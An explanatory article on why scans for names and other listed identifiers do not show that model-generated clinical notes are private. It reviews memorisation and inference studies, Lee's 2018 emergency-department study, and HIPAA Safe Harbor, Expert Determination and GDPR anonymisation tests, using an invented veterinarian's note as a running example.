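# Why a scan for names and other identifiers does not show that synthetic medical text is private

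## Synthetic medical text, identifier scans and the ways privacy can fail

Synthetic clinical text consists of medical notes written by a model, usually one that a hospital or research team has trained on or prompted with real notes, called the source records. Teams produce synthetic text because they can seldom share the source records. Before releasing it, they often run an identifier scan, in which a program searches the text for names, phone numbers, record numbers and other listed identifiers. The text passes if the program finds none.

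Here is an invented note that would pass.

> Veterinary surgeon in her fifties, the only one in the valley. Burns to both hands from the fire at the riding school, where she went back in for the horses. Alcohol dependence (F10.2), about a bottle of wine a day since her husband died; sons unaware.

The note contains no name, date, place name or number that belongs to her. Anyone who lives in the valley would still recognise her by the end of the second sentence, and would learn from the third something she has kept from her own children.

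Now suppose a model wrote this note after training on ten thousand real ones. The note may describe nobody, because the model could have combined a vet, a fire and a drinking problem from separate records. Or the vet may be a real patient whose record the model memorized. The scan gives zero hits in both cases. The question is whether a hospital can use a clean scan to determine which kind of note it is about to publish, and if not, what else it could use.

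### Why the text exists and how models produce it

Reviews disagree on how often privacy is the motive for making synthetic data. *A review on generative AI models for synthetic medical text, time series* (Loni, Poursalim and colleagues, 2025) found that it was the main aim across 52 publications, ahead of making up for shortages of data and of examples of rare conditions. *A Scoping Review of Synthetic Data Generation by Language Models* (Rao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classified only four of 59 studies as making synthetic data for privacy, while most made it to train other models. The motive matters less than who can get the text, because even text made to train a classifier can reach strangers if it is shared, and 30 of those 59 studies describe their data as open or partly open to others.

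One way to produce synthetic notes is to train a model on real ones. Training adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts each next word of the real notes well, and the model then generates new notes the same way, by predicting each next word. Most of what it learns is general, such as the usual structure of a discharge summary. It can also retain details specific to one training record, which researchers call memorisation. About a third of the studies that Rao and colleagues reviewed used this kind of training.

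Prompting is more common, and about three quarters of the studies use it (some use both methods). Researchers give a ready-made model instructions, and sometimes a real note or phrases from one. *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026) used 127 real case notes as examples in its prompts for a corpus of 3,137 synthetic ones. *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection* used short annotated phrases from Spanish psychiatric records, which were already published and had been checked by hand for identifying information. It concludes that the output carried no risk of containing patient information. That is easy to believe for phrases like these, but would be much harder to believe if the prompt contained a whole note, with details like those about the vet and her horses. Other prompts contain only instructions, so no source record can leak unless the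 model memorised it in its original training.

A model can also write from structured fields, turning an age, a sex and a diagnosis code, for example, into prose. The fields leave out details such as the horses, but such a model usually learned to turn fields into prose from real notes, so it too could have memorised some of them.

### Inside an identifier scan

Most detectors in a scan come from de-identification software, which removes identifiers from real notes. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) describes an open-source toolkit with all the usual parts.

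The simplest scan compares each word with US Census lists of names and places, and uses a stop list to suppress some of the false matches. If the hospital supplies the patient's own details from the structured record, the program can search for those directly.

Pattern matching finds identifiers with a regular format, such as dates, phone numbers, email addresses and record numbers. Some numbering schemes include a check digit computed from the other digits, and the program can recompute it to rule out strings that match the format but have the wrong check digit.

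Trained detectors use context. A neural network trained on notes in which people have marked the identifiers can flag a surname that appears on no list. Burkin adds a large language model, which processes the note in chunks of 2,000 characters and returns the strings it classifies as identifying. The program discards any string that does not occur in the note and combines the results from all the detectors.

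The last step in scanning synthetic text is to count the hits. Some teams count all of them, while others count only identifiers that also occur in the source records. *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (Steier, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2025) calls the second measure PII replay, where PII stands for personally identifiable information. The choice matters because a model can invent names that are not in the source records. The paper also notes that replaying a common first name carries little risk, while replaying a full name carries more.

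In 1,307 intensive-care nursing notes containing 889 marked identifiers, Burkin's most sensitive combination of detection methods found all but ten (98.9%), but barely more than half of what it flagged was an identifier. Pattern matching alone found about a quarter of the identifiers in the companion set of notes used for tuning. Detection also depends heavily on context. In discharge summaries that Burkin had refilled with fictional identifiers, a detector from Stanford and Penn found over 99% of the identifiers whose surrounding text revealed their type, but only 41% of the names whose surrounding text did not.

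The older tools scored lower on real notes from a single specialty. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Texas. (PHI is protected health information, in practice often the 18 kinds of identifier listed in the US HIPAA privacy rules.) Pattern matching found 57% of the identifiers, many of them probably dates, which made up 72% of the total. Stanford's TiDE system found 76% without the list of patient details it normally relies on, and the language model with the best balance of recall and precision found 96%. The human annotators also missed identifiers. The language models flagged 414 strings that the annotators had not marked, and an expert who checked 49 of them found that all were genuine.

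A scanner's detection rate can also change with the kind of text it scans. In *Measuring the gap*, Cornelius and Rinaldi (2026) trained name detectors on a general privacy dataset and scored them by F1, which combines recall and precision and has a maximum of 1. The detectors scored 0.99 on text from the same dataset but 0.64 on clinical notes. For contact details, the score fell from nearly 1 to 0.10. Synthetic notes differ in style from real ones, so a hospital cannot assume that its scanner's recall will be the same on both.

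### Missed identifiers and unlisted facts

All of these figures concern how often the scanner misses identifiers that are on its list. Better detectors miss fewer, and 98.9% is already good. But even a scanner with perfect recall would pass the vet's note, because the identifying detail, "went back in for the horses", is not on the list.

Researchers usually distinguish direct identifiers, which name or number one person on their own, from indirect identifiers (or quasi-identifiers), which many people share but which can single someone out in combination. Her occupation, age band and injury are all indirect identifiers. Researchers also use the term "implicit features" for anything other than a listed identifier that carries information about a source record, including combinations of facts and subtler traces such as a pattern of word use.

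For synthetic text, facts that are not on the list of identifiers are the more serious privacy problem. A hospital can remove names from the source records before giving them to the model, which leaves few real names for it to reproduce. The other facts stay in because they make the notes worth imitating.

Lengthening the list of identifiers helps up to a point. In the Texas study, a language model prompted with HIPAA's 18 categories missed 211 identifiers, 61 of which were local: hospital abbreviations such as "TCH", names of buildings, and pager numbers. When Palacios and colleagues named four such categories in the prompt, the 61 misses fell to 13. Adding categories works for kinds of string that someone can describe in advance, but not for everything a neighbour might recognise. Steier and colleagues observe that almost any field could be a quasi-identifier, depending on what outsiders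 know. A list long enough to catch details like the horses would have to cover most of the note.

*Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can memorize details of patient records after identifiers are filtered out. The researchers generated 5,000 artificial patient records and added 100 canaries, planted records that each contained an invented drug name such as "Mabsartinib". They inserted each canary between 1 and 64 times. They then used an automatic filter to replace names, phone numbers, emails and addresses with placeholders, and trained a model on the filtered records. To test for memorization, they gave the model the start of each canary and measured how strongly it predicted the invented drug.

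Scrubbing did little to protect the drug names. The model trained on scrubbed records generally behaved like one trained on the untouched records, and it readily predicted the drug names when the canaries had appeared many times. Asking a strong language model to rewrite each record and replace any rare detail with a plausible fiction protected the names much better.

The filter they used was weak and found only a third of the identifiers in Burkin's nursing notes, but even a flawless filter working from the same list would have left "Mabsartinib" in the text. Better objections to the result are that a coined word is more distinctive than most real facts, and that Zhao and colleagues measured leakage from a trained model, whereas a hospital that releases synthetic notes releases only text.

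### Codes for people and codes for conditions

Medical records contain two kinds of codes that are easy to confuse. A medical record number or insurance number refers to one person. It is a direct identifier on the HIPAA list, and a scanner should find it. A diagnosis code from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) refers to a condition, and everyone with the condition shares it. F10.2 in the vet's note, for example, means alcohol dependence. A diagnosis code does not identify anyone by itself, although the code for a very rare disease can be an indirect identifier.

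A team that reports removing "all codes" may mean either kind, and the privacy gained is quite different. Deleting F10.2 from a note leaves the words "alcohol dependence", and deleting those words still leaves the mention of a bottle of wine a day. Clinicians routinely work out past diagnoses from the wording of notes, and software can attempt the same. Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, tested language models on this task, labelling 380 notes for the presence or absence of 29 conditions. When a model writes from structured fields, it receives the diagnosis as a code and can express it in prose, so searching the output for ICD codes does not show whether the diagnosis is still there.

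### Three ways to lose privacy

Re-identification means working out which real person a record or passage is about. An attacker does this by combining the released text with outside knowledge, which may be only local memory or a newspaper. *Generation of Synthetic Clinical Text*, a systematic review of 94 studies (Alshaikhdeeb, Hemedan and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a note containing the phrase "the accident was widely reported in the press". A reader who finds the press report can learn the person's name from it.

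In attribute disclosure, or attribute inference, an attacker who already knows someone and a few facts about them learns something new. The vet's neighbour, for example, knows about the fire and the burns, and learns about the drinking. Steier and colleagues describe a procedure for data in tables, in which the attacker finds the synthetic records that most closely match the known facts and guesses the most common value of the missing field. None of those records needs to be a copy of the person's real record. A correct guess is therefore weak evidence of a leak, because it may rest on a general pattern. If most burns patients in the data smoke, "smoker" will often be right for people whose records the model never saw.

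Membership inference means working out whether a given person's record was among the source records. The attacker already has all or much of that record and learns only whether it was included. How much this reveals depends on what the source records have in common. In Steier and colleagues' example, the synthetic dataset is about breast cancer, so learning that someone's record was included amounts to a diagnosis. For a general hospital's notes, it adds little beyond the fact that the person was a patient there, though an attack that works reliably would still show that the text carries traces of individual records.

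The simplest membership attack needs only the released text from the hospital. The attacker measures how close the target's real note is to its nearest synthetic neighbour and guesses "member" if the distance is small. *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes* uses this method in its audit, comparing the 127 notes that served as prompt examples with more than 60,000 real notes that did not, to test whether the examples are closer to the synthetic corpus. The summary score is the AUC, which is 0.5 if the attack ranks members above non-members no better than chance and 1.0 if it ranks them perfectly. The team set its alarm level at 0.55 before running the audit so that nobody could adjust it afterwards. Stronger attackers can also query the generator or train imitation models on similar records. Steier and colleagues call access to such records an "arguably unrealistic" assumption.

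Removing names protects least against attribute disclosure and membership inference, because in both the attacker already has a particular person in mind and does not need to find her name in the text.

### How researchers have tested for privacy

Alshaikhdeeb and colleagues sort the tests in the 94 studies they reviewed into four groups: similarity to real notes, structure, usefulness and privacy. Tests of usefulness were the most common. Their table lists privacy as a purpose of 14 studies and as something evaluated in 10.

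The simplest privacy test in the review is Lee's, from 2018, which checked the generated text for PII or PHI. Other teams used similarity scores and counted a close match to a real record against the synthetic one. The review acknowledges that this puts privacy in direct conflict with quality, because developers also try to raise similarity as a sign of quality. Several studies used perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a text. Any good model should have low perplexity on real notes, so perplexity alone cannot distinguish a model that has learned medicine from one that has memorized patients' records. Melamud and Shivade tested privacy more directly by comparing a model trained with a given note to one trained without it. A few studies reported the epsilon of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the output.

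Libbi and colleagues had people read generated Dutch notes. The readers found real identities mixed with false details and, in some cases, long passages copied from the originals, including real medications. The review says this mixing may protect patients naturally, but that the copied passages are a danger if a combination of medications is unique to one patient. It recommends human checks alongside automatic metrics. It also recommends de-identifying the source records before generation, which is a use for detectors.

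These tests do not form a standard. Loni and colleagues name the lack of a reliable measure of re-identification risk as the main research gap. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) compares four prominent generators of structured health records and finds that membership inference is the only privacy test the developers of all four report. But their versions of the test differ in what the attacker sees, how the attacker decides whether a record was in the training data, and how the developers score the result, so the results are difficult to compare.

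Alshaikhdeeb and colleagues write that the absence of PII and PHI does not stop the threats, since "some attacks used implicit features to re-identify individuals". They cite no particular attack at that point and ran none themselves. Their reasoning holds for the vet without an experiment, but only attacks on actual text can show how often synthetic notes expose real patients in this way.

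## The 2018 emergency-department study that found no names in its output

When a patient arrives at an emergency department, someone types a few words about why they came, such as "shortness of breath", called the chief complaint. In *Natural language generation for electronic health records* (2018), Lee, a researcher at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, trained a model to write chief complaints, checked its output for names and found none. The paper gives enough detail to judge how much that result shows about privacy.

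The data came from New York City's health department and covered about 5.5 million visits between January 2016 and August 2017. For each visit, the model received the patient's age group, gender and diagnosis, the hospital, how the patient arrived and left, and the month and year. Lee coded these fields as a row of 403 zeros and ones. One part of the model compressed the row into a shorter list of numbers, and another part used that list to write the patient's complaint one word at a time. For a woman of 20 to 24 with asthma, it wrote "shortness of breath", while the real entry was "shortness of breath on and off x 3 week".

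### The search for 84 names

The health department receives a hash value (a scrambled code) in place of each patient's name, and the complaint field seldom contains personal details. A few complaints did name people such as referring doctors and police officers, so Lee tested whether those names would reappear in the output.

Nobody had a list of the names in the complaints, so Lee built one using word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program learns these vectors from a body of text and gives similar numbers to words that occur in similar surroundings. Surnames that often follow "dr", for example, end up close together. Lee trained word vectors on all the complaints, picked a known name at random and retrieved the 100 words nearest to it. He added any new names among them to the list and repeated the process until he found no more. The final list had 84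 names, all belonging to physicians according to the results section.

He then counted the complaints that contained one of the names. There were 224 among 1.6 million real complaints outside the training set, and none among the 1.6 million that the model wrote for the same visits.

A search like this can miss a name that people use differently from the others, and Lee calls the list "by no means exhaustive". The bigger limitation is that the search did not look for patients' names, so it could not have caught a leaked one.

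### Why zero was the likely result

Lee expected to find no names because of how the program chose words. At each step, the model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, and under greedy sampling the program always takes the most probable one. If the model has written "sent by dr" and gives twenty surnames a 4% chance each and the word "for" a 20% chance, greedy sampling will write "for" every time, even though the surnames together are four times as likely. A name appears only if it is more probable than every other word, and these names were rare, averaging fewer than three real complaints each.

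Lee also tried drawing words at random according to their probabilities. With this method, a model that had learned the real frequencies perfectly would produce about as many names as the hospital staff did, or some 224 in 1.6 million complaints. But Lee used random drawing only to compare text quality, and counted names only in the greedy output. The count of zero names therefore applies to one setting of the program. The model may still have learned the names, which would matter if someone shared the model itself or changed the setting.

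Lee had also filtered out much of the rare material before training. He dropped 240,343 records that contained a word occurring fewer than ten times, and 490,958 whose complaints ran to more than 18 words, mainly to keep the model small and the sentences manageable. As a result, the training data contained no doctor's surname that had occurred fewer than ten times in the original data.

These choices also protect identifying details other than names. If the vet from the riding-school fire had come to one of these hospitals, her complaint might have mentioned the horses. Given only that the patient was a woman in her fifties with burns, the greedy model would most likely write something like "burn to hand", because that fits most such patients. It wrote 3,597 different sentences for the 50,000 visits in the test set, or about one for every fourteen visits, and a sentence shared by that many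 visits does little to identify a patient.

I think Lee's synthetic complaints are probably fairly safe to read on their own because they are short and generic, which the name count does not measure. The generic wording is also a drawback. Lee points out that epidemiologists watch chief complaints for new words that may signal an outbreak, and that this model would leave those words out.

### An upper bound for 84 names

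A count of zero puts an upper limit on how often the model is likely to write these names. If each complaint independently has a chance *p* of containing one, the chance of seeing none in *n* complaints is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*). This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so if the true rate were above 3/*n*, a count of zero would come up less than 5% of the time.

With *n* at 1.6 million, the limit is 1.9 per million, or about one complaint in 530,000. The real complaints contained a name about once in 7,000, so the model's rate is at least 75 times lower. (Lee's description of how he split the data implies 1.2 million complaints, which would make the limit one in 400,000.)

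The complaints are not independent, though, because greedy sampling always gives the same sentence for the same fields, and often gives the same sentence for different fields. If the test set's ratio of different sentences to visits held for all 1.6 million visits, there would be about 115,000 different sentences, and the limit would loosen to one in 38,000 of them. The ratio probably falls as the number of visits grows, which would loosen the limit further. The limit applies only to new text from the model, so it doesn't matter to someone who publishes exactly the 1.6 million complaints that Lee searched, which contain none of the 84 names.

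That limit applies only to those 84 names. To get a similar limit for, say, rare injuries or sentences copied from a single patient, someone would have to search the output for them and count. Lee's check did not include this, so it sets no limit on how often they appear.

The paper also reports that 1,144 of the 3,597 different sentences in the output were new. The other 2,453, about two thirds, match a real complaint word for word. Most are probably stock phrases that thousands of patients share, and copying those harms nobody. But if a few had belonged to one patient each, the search would still have found no names.

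The printed samples also contain diagnosis codes. For a woman aged 85 to 89 with back trouble, greedy sampling produced "lower back pain m549". Beam search, which tracks several candidate sentences at once, produced "back pain m545 low back pain i10" among others. The M54 codes stand for back pain and I10 for high blood pressure. The real complaint also contained "i10", followed by "needs dialysis", which none of the printed synthetic versions repeats. High blood pressure is so common at that age that the match is no evidence of a leak, and the absence of any mention of dialysis is mildly reassuring. Still, the codes are health information about anyone the text can be tied to, and a search for doctors' names cannot find them.

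Lee knew that ordinary facts can identify people. The table of samples omits the hospital, the month and year, and how each patient arrived and left, "to increase patient anonymity". Releasing the synthetic complaints with the fields used to generate them would reveal the omitted facts.

### What Lee claimed

According to the results section, the model removed PII only "in this limited sense". The methods section describes chief complaints as a poor test because they contain so few identifiers to begin with. Triage notes, which are longer and more sensitive, would be a harder test.

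Lee goes further in the abstract, claiming that the synthetic complaints include none of the PII in the training data. A search for 84 names is limited evidence for that. Lee also hopes that, combined with a model that invents the other fields, the method will let hospitals share data "without compromising patient privacy". In a June 2018 preprint with the same title, Lee made the same claim about PII but wrote only of "facilitating data sharing". The phrase about patient privacy appeared in the November version, although the name count had not changed.

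### Later studies that count identifiers

Lee's early study used a modest test, but it still matters because some later researchers rely on such counts. *Generating Synthetic Free-text Medical Records with Low Re-identification Risk* (Belkadi, Ren and colleagues, 2024) reports a re-identification risk of 3.5%. That figure is not the share of patients an outsider could identify, though many readers will take it that way.

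Their system rewrites one real letter at a time. A program blanks out the identifiers it finds, along with a chosen share of the other nouns, verbs and adjectives, but leaves medical problems, tests and treatments in place. A language model trained on clinical notes then fills each blank with a word that fits. The 3.5% is the rate at which the model put a blanked identifier back, counting only identifiers longer than two tokens (words or pieces of words). In the team's tests, the program found 96% of the identifiers covered by HIPAA and 92% of those on a longer list that includes professions and doctors' names.

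Both measures are sensible, but neither covers the medical story, which the system deliberately keeps. The paper prints two synthetic versions of one letter. The patient is "Mr. vines", 72, in one and "Mr. sparks", 61, in the other, and many of the dates differ. In both, he has diabetes, several stents and a failing heart, is being evaluated for a transplant, and went into hospital after about three days of fatigue, nausea and poor sleep. Both versions also give his blood pressure as 82/50 and list the same three findings from his heart tracing. Details that appear in both versions almost certainly come from the original letter. A relative who knew about the transplant evaluation might well recognise him under either name.

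Chuang, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Privacy amidst Innovation with Large Language Models*, ran a much more thorough count. They took 9,817 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, an intensive-care database whose identifiers are replaced by placeholders, and filled the placeholders with invented names, dates, places and numbers. This improves on Lee's search because the team knew exactly which identifiers were in the text. Three language models then wrote synthetic notes from these summaries.

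The results depended heavily on the prompt. The table shows the share of synthetic notes that contained each kind of identifier, with the range across the three models.

| Prompt | Names | Places | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole note | 3–5% | 32–85% | 40–87% |
| The note without numbers and symbols | 1–4% | 50–59% | 0.03% or less |
| Key phrases only | none | 23–30% | 0.02% or less |

Chuang and colleagues conclude that notes written from key phrases protect privacy, and suggest deleting place names from the phrases to deal with the remaining hits. The table shows that key phrases are by far the safest of the three prompts for listed identifiers. But they also carry the rest of the patient's story into the synthetic note. The sample in the paper describes a patient with abdominal pain who had a stent put in, and whose keyhole gallbladder operation became open surgery because of complications.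 Many people share that history, but a rarer one could reach the output in the same way.

The team also counted notes that contained several kinds of identifier, because a combination might lead back to the patient. When the prompts were whole notes, each model produced between 278 and 580 synthetic notes with at least two kinds. The concern about combinations is valid, but the team considered only the kinds of identifier on the list.

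Other studies rely on cleaning the source records. In *Privacy-, linguistic-, and information-preserving synthesis of clinical documentation through generative agents* (2025), van Velzen, van der Willigen and colleagues worked from the records of 13 patients with low back pain at a single physiotherapy clinic. They deleted the patients' names, addresses, and contact and insurance details, and gave the doctors and physiotherapists invented names. Language models then wrote new Dutch records, using the cleaned ones as examples of style and structure. The benchmarks listed in the methods cover diversity, vocabulary, meaning and whether a classifier can tell synthetic text from real. A synthetic record could score well on all of them while repeating one patient's circumstances. That would probably do little harm here, since the patients consented and back pain is common. A hospital that used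 the same procedure on ten thousand psychiatric records could not assume that its patients had consented or that their conditions were common.

Researchers had a broader test available well before these studies. In *Generation and evaluation of artificial mental health records for Natural Language Processing*, Ive, Viani and colleagues (2020) name Lee's study as the closest to their own, but they began with already de-identified records and asked what else might leak. Alshaikhdeeb and colleagues use a phrase from this paper, about an accident "widely reported in the press", as an example.

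Ive and colleagues picked training sentences that contained a rare sequence of two, three or five words. They gave the model key phrases from each sentence, plus some clinical information, and checked whether the rare sequence appeared in the output. The output contained 48% of the rare word pairs, but 40% had already been in the key phrases, so the model supplied the other 8%. They judge the risk to be low.

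The results for five-word sequences are less reassuring. The model reproduced 29% of the rare ones, although fewer than 1% had appeared in full in the key phrases. Some of these must have been easy guesses, because the key phrases could supply three or four of the five words and leave the model to add an "of" or a "the". Running the same test on sentences the model had never seen would show how much of the 29% came from such guesses and how much from memorization.

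## US and European privacy law: what is required beyond removing listed identifiers

Most identifier scans take their list from the Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law of 1996. The rule restricts how hospitals, insurers and their contractors share health information, but the restrictions end once the information no longer identifies anyone. A hospital can establish that in two ways. The first, Safe Harbor, contains the list and also sets a condition that no program can check by searching for strings. The second, Expert Determination, has no list, and neither does European law.

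### Safe Harbor

The eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, the government's online text of the rule, lists 18 kinds of identifier. A hospital using Safe Harbor must remove all of them, whether they belong to the patient or to a relative, employer or household member. They include names and places smaller than a state, though the first three digits of a ZIP code can stay if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people. The hospital must also reduce dates to the year and group ages over 89 as "90 or older". Fourteen more items on the list include phone numbers, record numbers, web addresses, fingerprints and photographs.

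Most of what a clinician writes is not on that list. A note can still include the diagnosis, the treatment, the patient's sex, an age under 90, an ordinary occupation, a bereavement and the story of how an injury happened. The vet's note contains none of the 17 items on the list.

The eighteenth item covers "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code". The US health department's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) gives the example of a patient whose occupation is listed as "current President of State University". Similarly, "the only veterinary surgeon in the valley" might qualify, though "veterinary surgeon" alone would not. A scanner cannot search for this item, because someone has to know how many people fit the description.

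Safe Harbor also requires that the hospital have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify a patient. HHS defines this as "clear and direct knowledge" and illustrates it with four cases:

- The hospital knows that a record gives the patient's job as former president of the state university.
- It knows that the researcher receiving the data has a relative in it and would recognise the relative's long series of operations.
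- It knows that the press covered a patient who gave birth to an unusually large number of children at once.
- Someone has told it that the recipient has a means of identifying patients.

The third case resembles the riding-school fire. HHS warns that free-text narratives about a patient's history or lifestyle may make the patient easy to identify.

Safe Harbor's actual-knowledge condition probably protects synthetic text only weakly. HHS does not count knowledge of re-identification studies as actual knowledge, because it wants Safe Harbor to stay simple. A hospital whose staff have read about memorisation can therefore still use it. Staff are also unlikely to read all of ten thousand generated notes, and a hospital can hardly have clear and direct knowledge of a note that nobody there has read. The item on unique characteristics applies regardless of what the hospital knows, but someone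 still has to look for those characteristics in the notes.

A scan can also flag text that the law allows. Safe Harbor does not generally require hospitals to remove doctors' names, so all 84 physicians' names in Lee's search were allowed to appear. HHS also says that "Newark, NJ" in a patient's intake notes may stay if nobody can tell whether it is the patient's address or something else, such as the site of a car crash.

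### Expert Determination

Under the second route, someone with statistical expertise must conclude that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the information, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must also document the analysis. HHS sets no numerical threshold for this risk and does not require the expert to have a particular academic degree.

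According to HHS, an outsider can link a record to a person only if the record is distinctive, another source attaches a name to the same facts, and there is a way to match the two. A birth date is risky because it never changes and appears in public registers. A blood glucose reading is much less risky because it varies and rarely leaves the hospital with a name attached. By this reasoning, much of a clinical note would do little to help a stranger identify the patient, even if no other patient has the same combination of readings. The fire is an exception because a local newspaper may have named the woman who went back in.

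An expert's decision depends on who will receive the text. They might approve the vet's note for a university team working on a secure server but reject it for a public website that her neighbours can read. Some experts also put an expiry date on their approval, because technology and the available outside data change.

Expert Determination comes much closer than a scan to answering the hospital's question, but it depends on the expert's judgement. It also has no separate test for membership inference, because the standard concerns whether someone could identify the person the information describes.

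### Identifiability in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. A person is identifiable if anyone could pick them out using "means reasonably likely to be used". The most detailed account of this test is *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft that updates a 2014 opinion. It comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators.

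The means of identification can be as simple as reading a document or searching the web. The chance of identification need not be zero, but it must be insignificant in practice, for instance because identifying someone would take disproportionate effort or because the law effectively prevents the attempt. The EDPB says a hospital may have to consider people such as neighbours, colleagues and investigative journalists, and it cautions against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try.

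A contract that forbids re-identification does not count as a legal ban, though it can support other safeguards. The EU's 2025 regulation on health data does ban re-identification by some users of that data, according to member states' comments in Table.Media's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026). A ban counts for less if there is evidence that people ignore it.

The EDPB treats a dataset without direct identifiers as plainly personal if its indirect identifiers clearly allow identification. For harder cases it proposes three criteria, which revise the 2014 tests of singling out, linking and inference:

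- **No Record Isolation.** The data contains no unique combination of details relating to one person.
- **No Linkage.** Nobody can connect a record to information about the same person elsewhere.
- **No Inference.** Nobody can use the data to learn something about a particular person that general knowledge would not have told them. Membership inference comes under this heading.

Data that meets all three criteria is anonymous. If it fails any of them, further analysis is needed to determine whether it is still anonymous. Real clinical notes will nearly always fail the first criterion, because the more detail a record contains, the more likely it is to be unique.

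A dataset counts as anonymous only if the protection works for everyone in it, so a good average score on a privacy test is not enough. If one note in a release of ten thousand synthetic notes makes a patient recognisable, the whole release is personal data unless the hospital handles that note separately.

But the attacker also needs some confidence in the result. In the EDPB's example, someone who infers the salaries of a large company's staff and gets one right, but can't tell which, has not made a successful inference. A stranger who knows that one of ten thousand notes is real, but not which one, is in much the same position. The vet's neighbour is better placed because she can check the note against what she knows about the fire.

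Mistakes can be expensive. Italy fined the data company IQVIA €7 million over supposedly anonymised data that was not anonymous, according to Hennis (2026), in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?*

### Who would have to recognise the patient

The same file can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. The EU Court of Justice addressed this in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The SRB, an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. As datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains, the SRB replaced their names with random codes that only it could trace back. It then passed the comments to an outside party.

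In *EDPS v SRB*, the Court of Justice of the EU held that opinions necessarily relate to the people who express them, but that coded data is personal data for a recipient only if the recipient could reasonably identify those people (Jones Day, *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision*, 2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB) still had to tell people who would receive their comments, because it could identify them when it collected the data. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data in the same words as the GDPR.

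A hospital that keeps its source records is in the SRB's position. If the model has reproduced the vet's record, the hospital can match the note to her, so the note is personal data for the hospital. The same note might be anonymous data for a research team abroad that has no way to identify her. The EDPB adds that the note is personal data for the team too if the team is reasonably likely to pass it to someone who may be able to identify her. A hospital that publishes the text openly can't rely on the team's inability to identify her, because the text will also reach people who know her.

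In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing an organisation-by-organisation test into the GDPR's definition of personal data. The member states rejected the change in their negotiating position of October 2026, which keeps the current definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Talks on a final text cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position, so the existing definition still applies. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) noted that part of the Commission's idea survived in a recital, a non-binding explanatory passage. The Commission's version would mainly have helped recipients of synthetic notes, and would have done little for a hospital that could match the notes to its own patients.

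### Whether an invented patient's note is personal data

Part of the legal debate is whether these tests apply to fully synthetic text at all. *Navigating the Grey Zone*, an April 2026 interview from SYNTHIA, a European project on synthetic health data, takes its title from that uncertainty.

The argument for leaving synthetic text outside privacy law is that it describes no real person. Regulators already accept that information derived from personal records can stop being personal. HHS gives the example of a health plan reporting that the average age of its members is 45, which is not PHI even though the figure comes from individual records. The EDPB gives a similar example, the statement "Green is a popular colour". Someone might use it to guess that a person named Connor likes green, but that does not make it data about Connor.

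A synthetic note is far more detailed than an average, and the model may have copied some of that detail from one patient. Calling the note synthetic does not change whom it describes. The European Data Protection Board holds that information can relate to a person even if revealing the connection takes some work. It also lists synthetic data and AI models among the things an attacker can query with known facts about a person to learn new ones.

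Each argument is right about some notes, depending on whether learning the information requires one patient's own record. The EDPB suggests a way to find out. Suppose we generate synthetic text from all the source records, then remove everything about the vet from those records and generate new text in the same way. If a reader can learn about her drinking equally well from both texts, the inference rests on patterns among other people. If the reader can learn about it only from the first text, the inference relies on her record, and that text relates to her.

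This is a good test in principle, but it would take a lot of computation. The hospital would have to retrain its model for each patient it wanted to check and generate many samples from each version to allow for random word choice. Differential privacy is based on the same comparison, but limits the difference in advance for every patient.

The model needs its own assessment if the hospital shares it. In Opinion 28/2024, from December 2024, the EDPB concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. For the model to be anonymous, the chance of extracting that data, or of obtaining it by accident through ordinary prompts, must be insignificant. A model that fails this test can still produce a set of notes that does not identify anyone.

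The European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) recommend that developers consider using synthetic data in place of personal data. But a hospital that trains a model on patients' notes is processing personal data, and it needs a legal basis for that even if the model's output is anonymous.

### The vet's note under each test

The table applies the tests to the vet's note in two cases, one where the model reproduced a real patient's record and one where it invented the note.

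| Test | Real patient | Invented patient |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier scan | Passes | Passes |
| Safe Harbor | Fails if "the only one in the valley" counts as a unique characteristic, or if the hospital knows the note could identify her | Passes: no patient to identify |
| Expert Determination | Fails for open publication; may pass for a distant team on a secure server | Passes, if the expert can establish that she is invented |
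| GDPR | Personal data for the hospital and for anyone likely to be able to identify her; may be anonymous for the distant team | Anonymous: nothing depends on a patient's record |

For a real patient, Safe Harbor and the GDPR differ most when nobody has read her note. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital then has no actual knowledge that the note could identify her, and it might argue that a mention of an unnamed valley is not a unique identifying characteristic. Under the GDPR, it doesn't matter whether the hospital has read the note, because her neighbours could still recognise her from it.

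The model might also combine a real vet's burns with another patient's drinking in one note. Her neighbours would recognise her and wrongly believe the drinking was hers. The hospital could not defend publishing the note by pointing out that the drinking was someone else's, because the note would still reveal that she had been a patient.

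## Rare combinations of facts that identify a patient without a name

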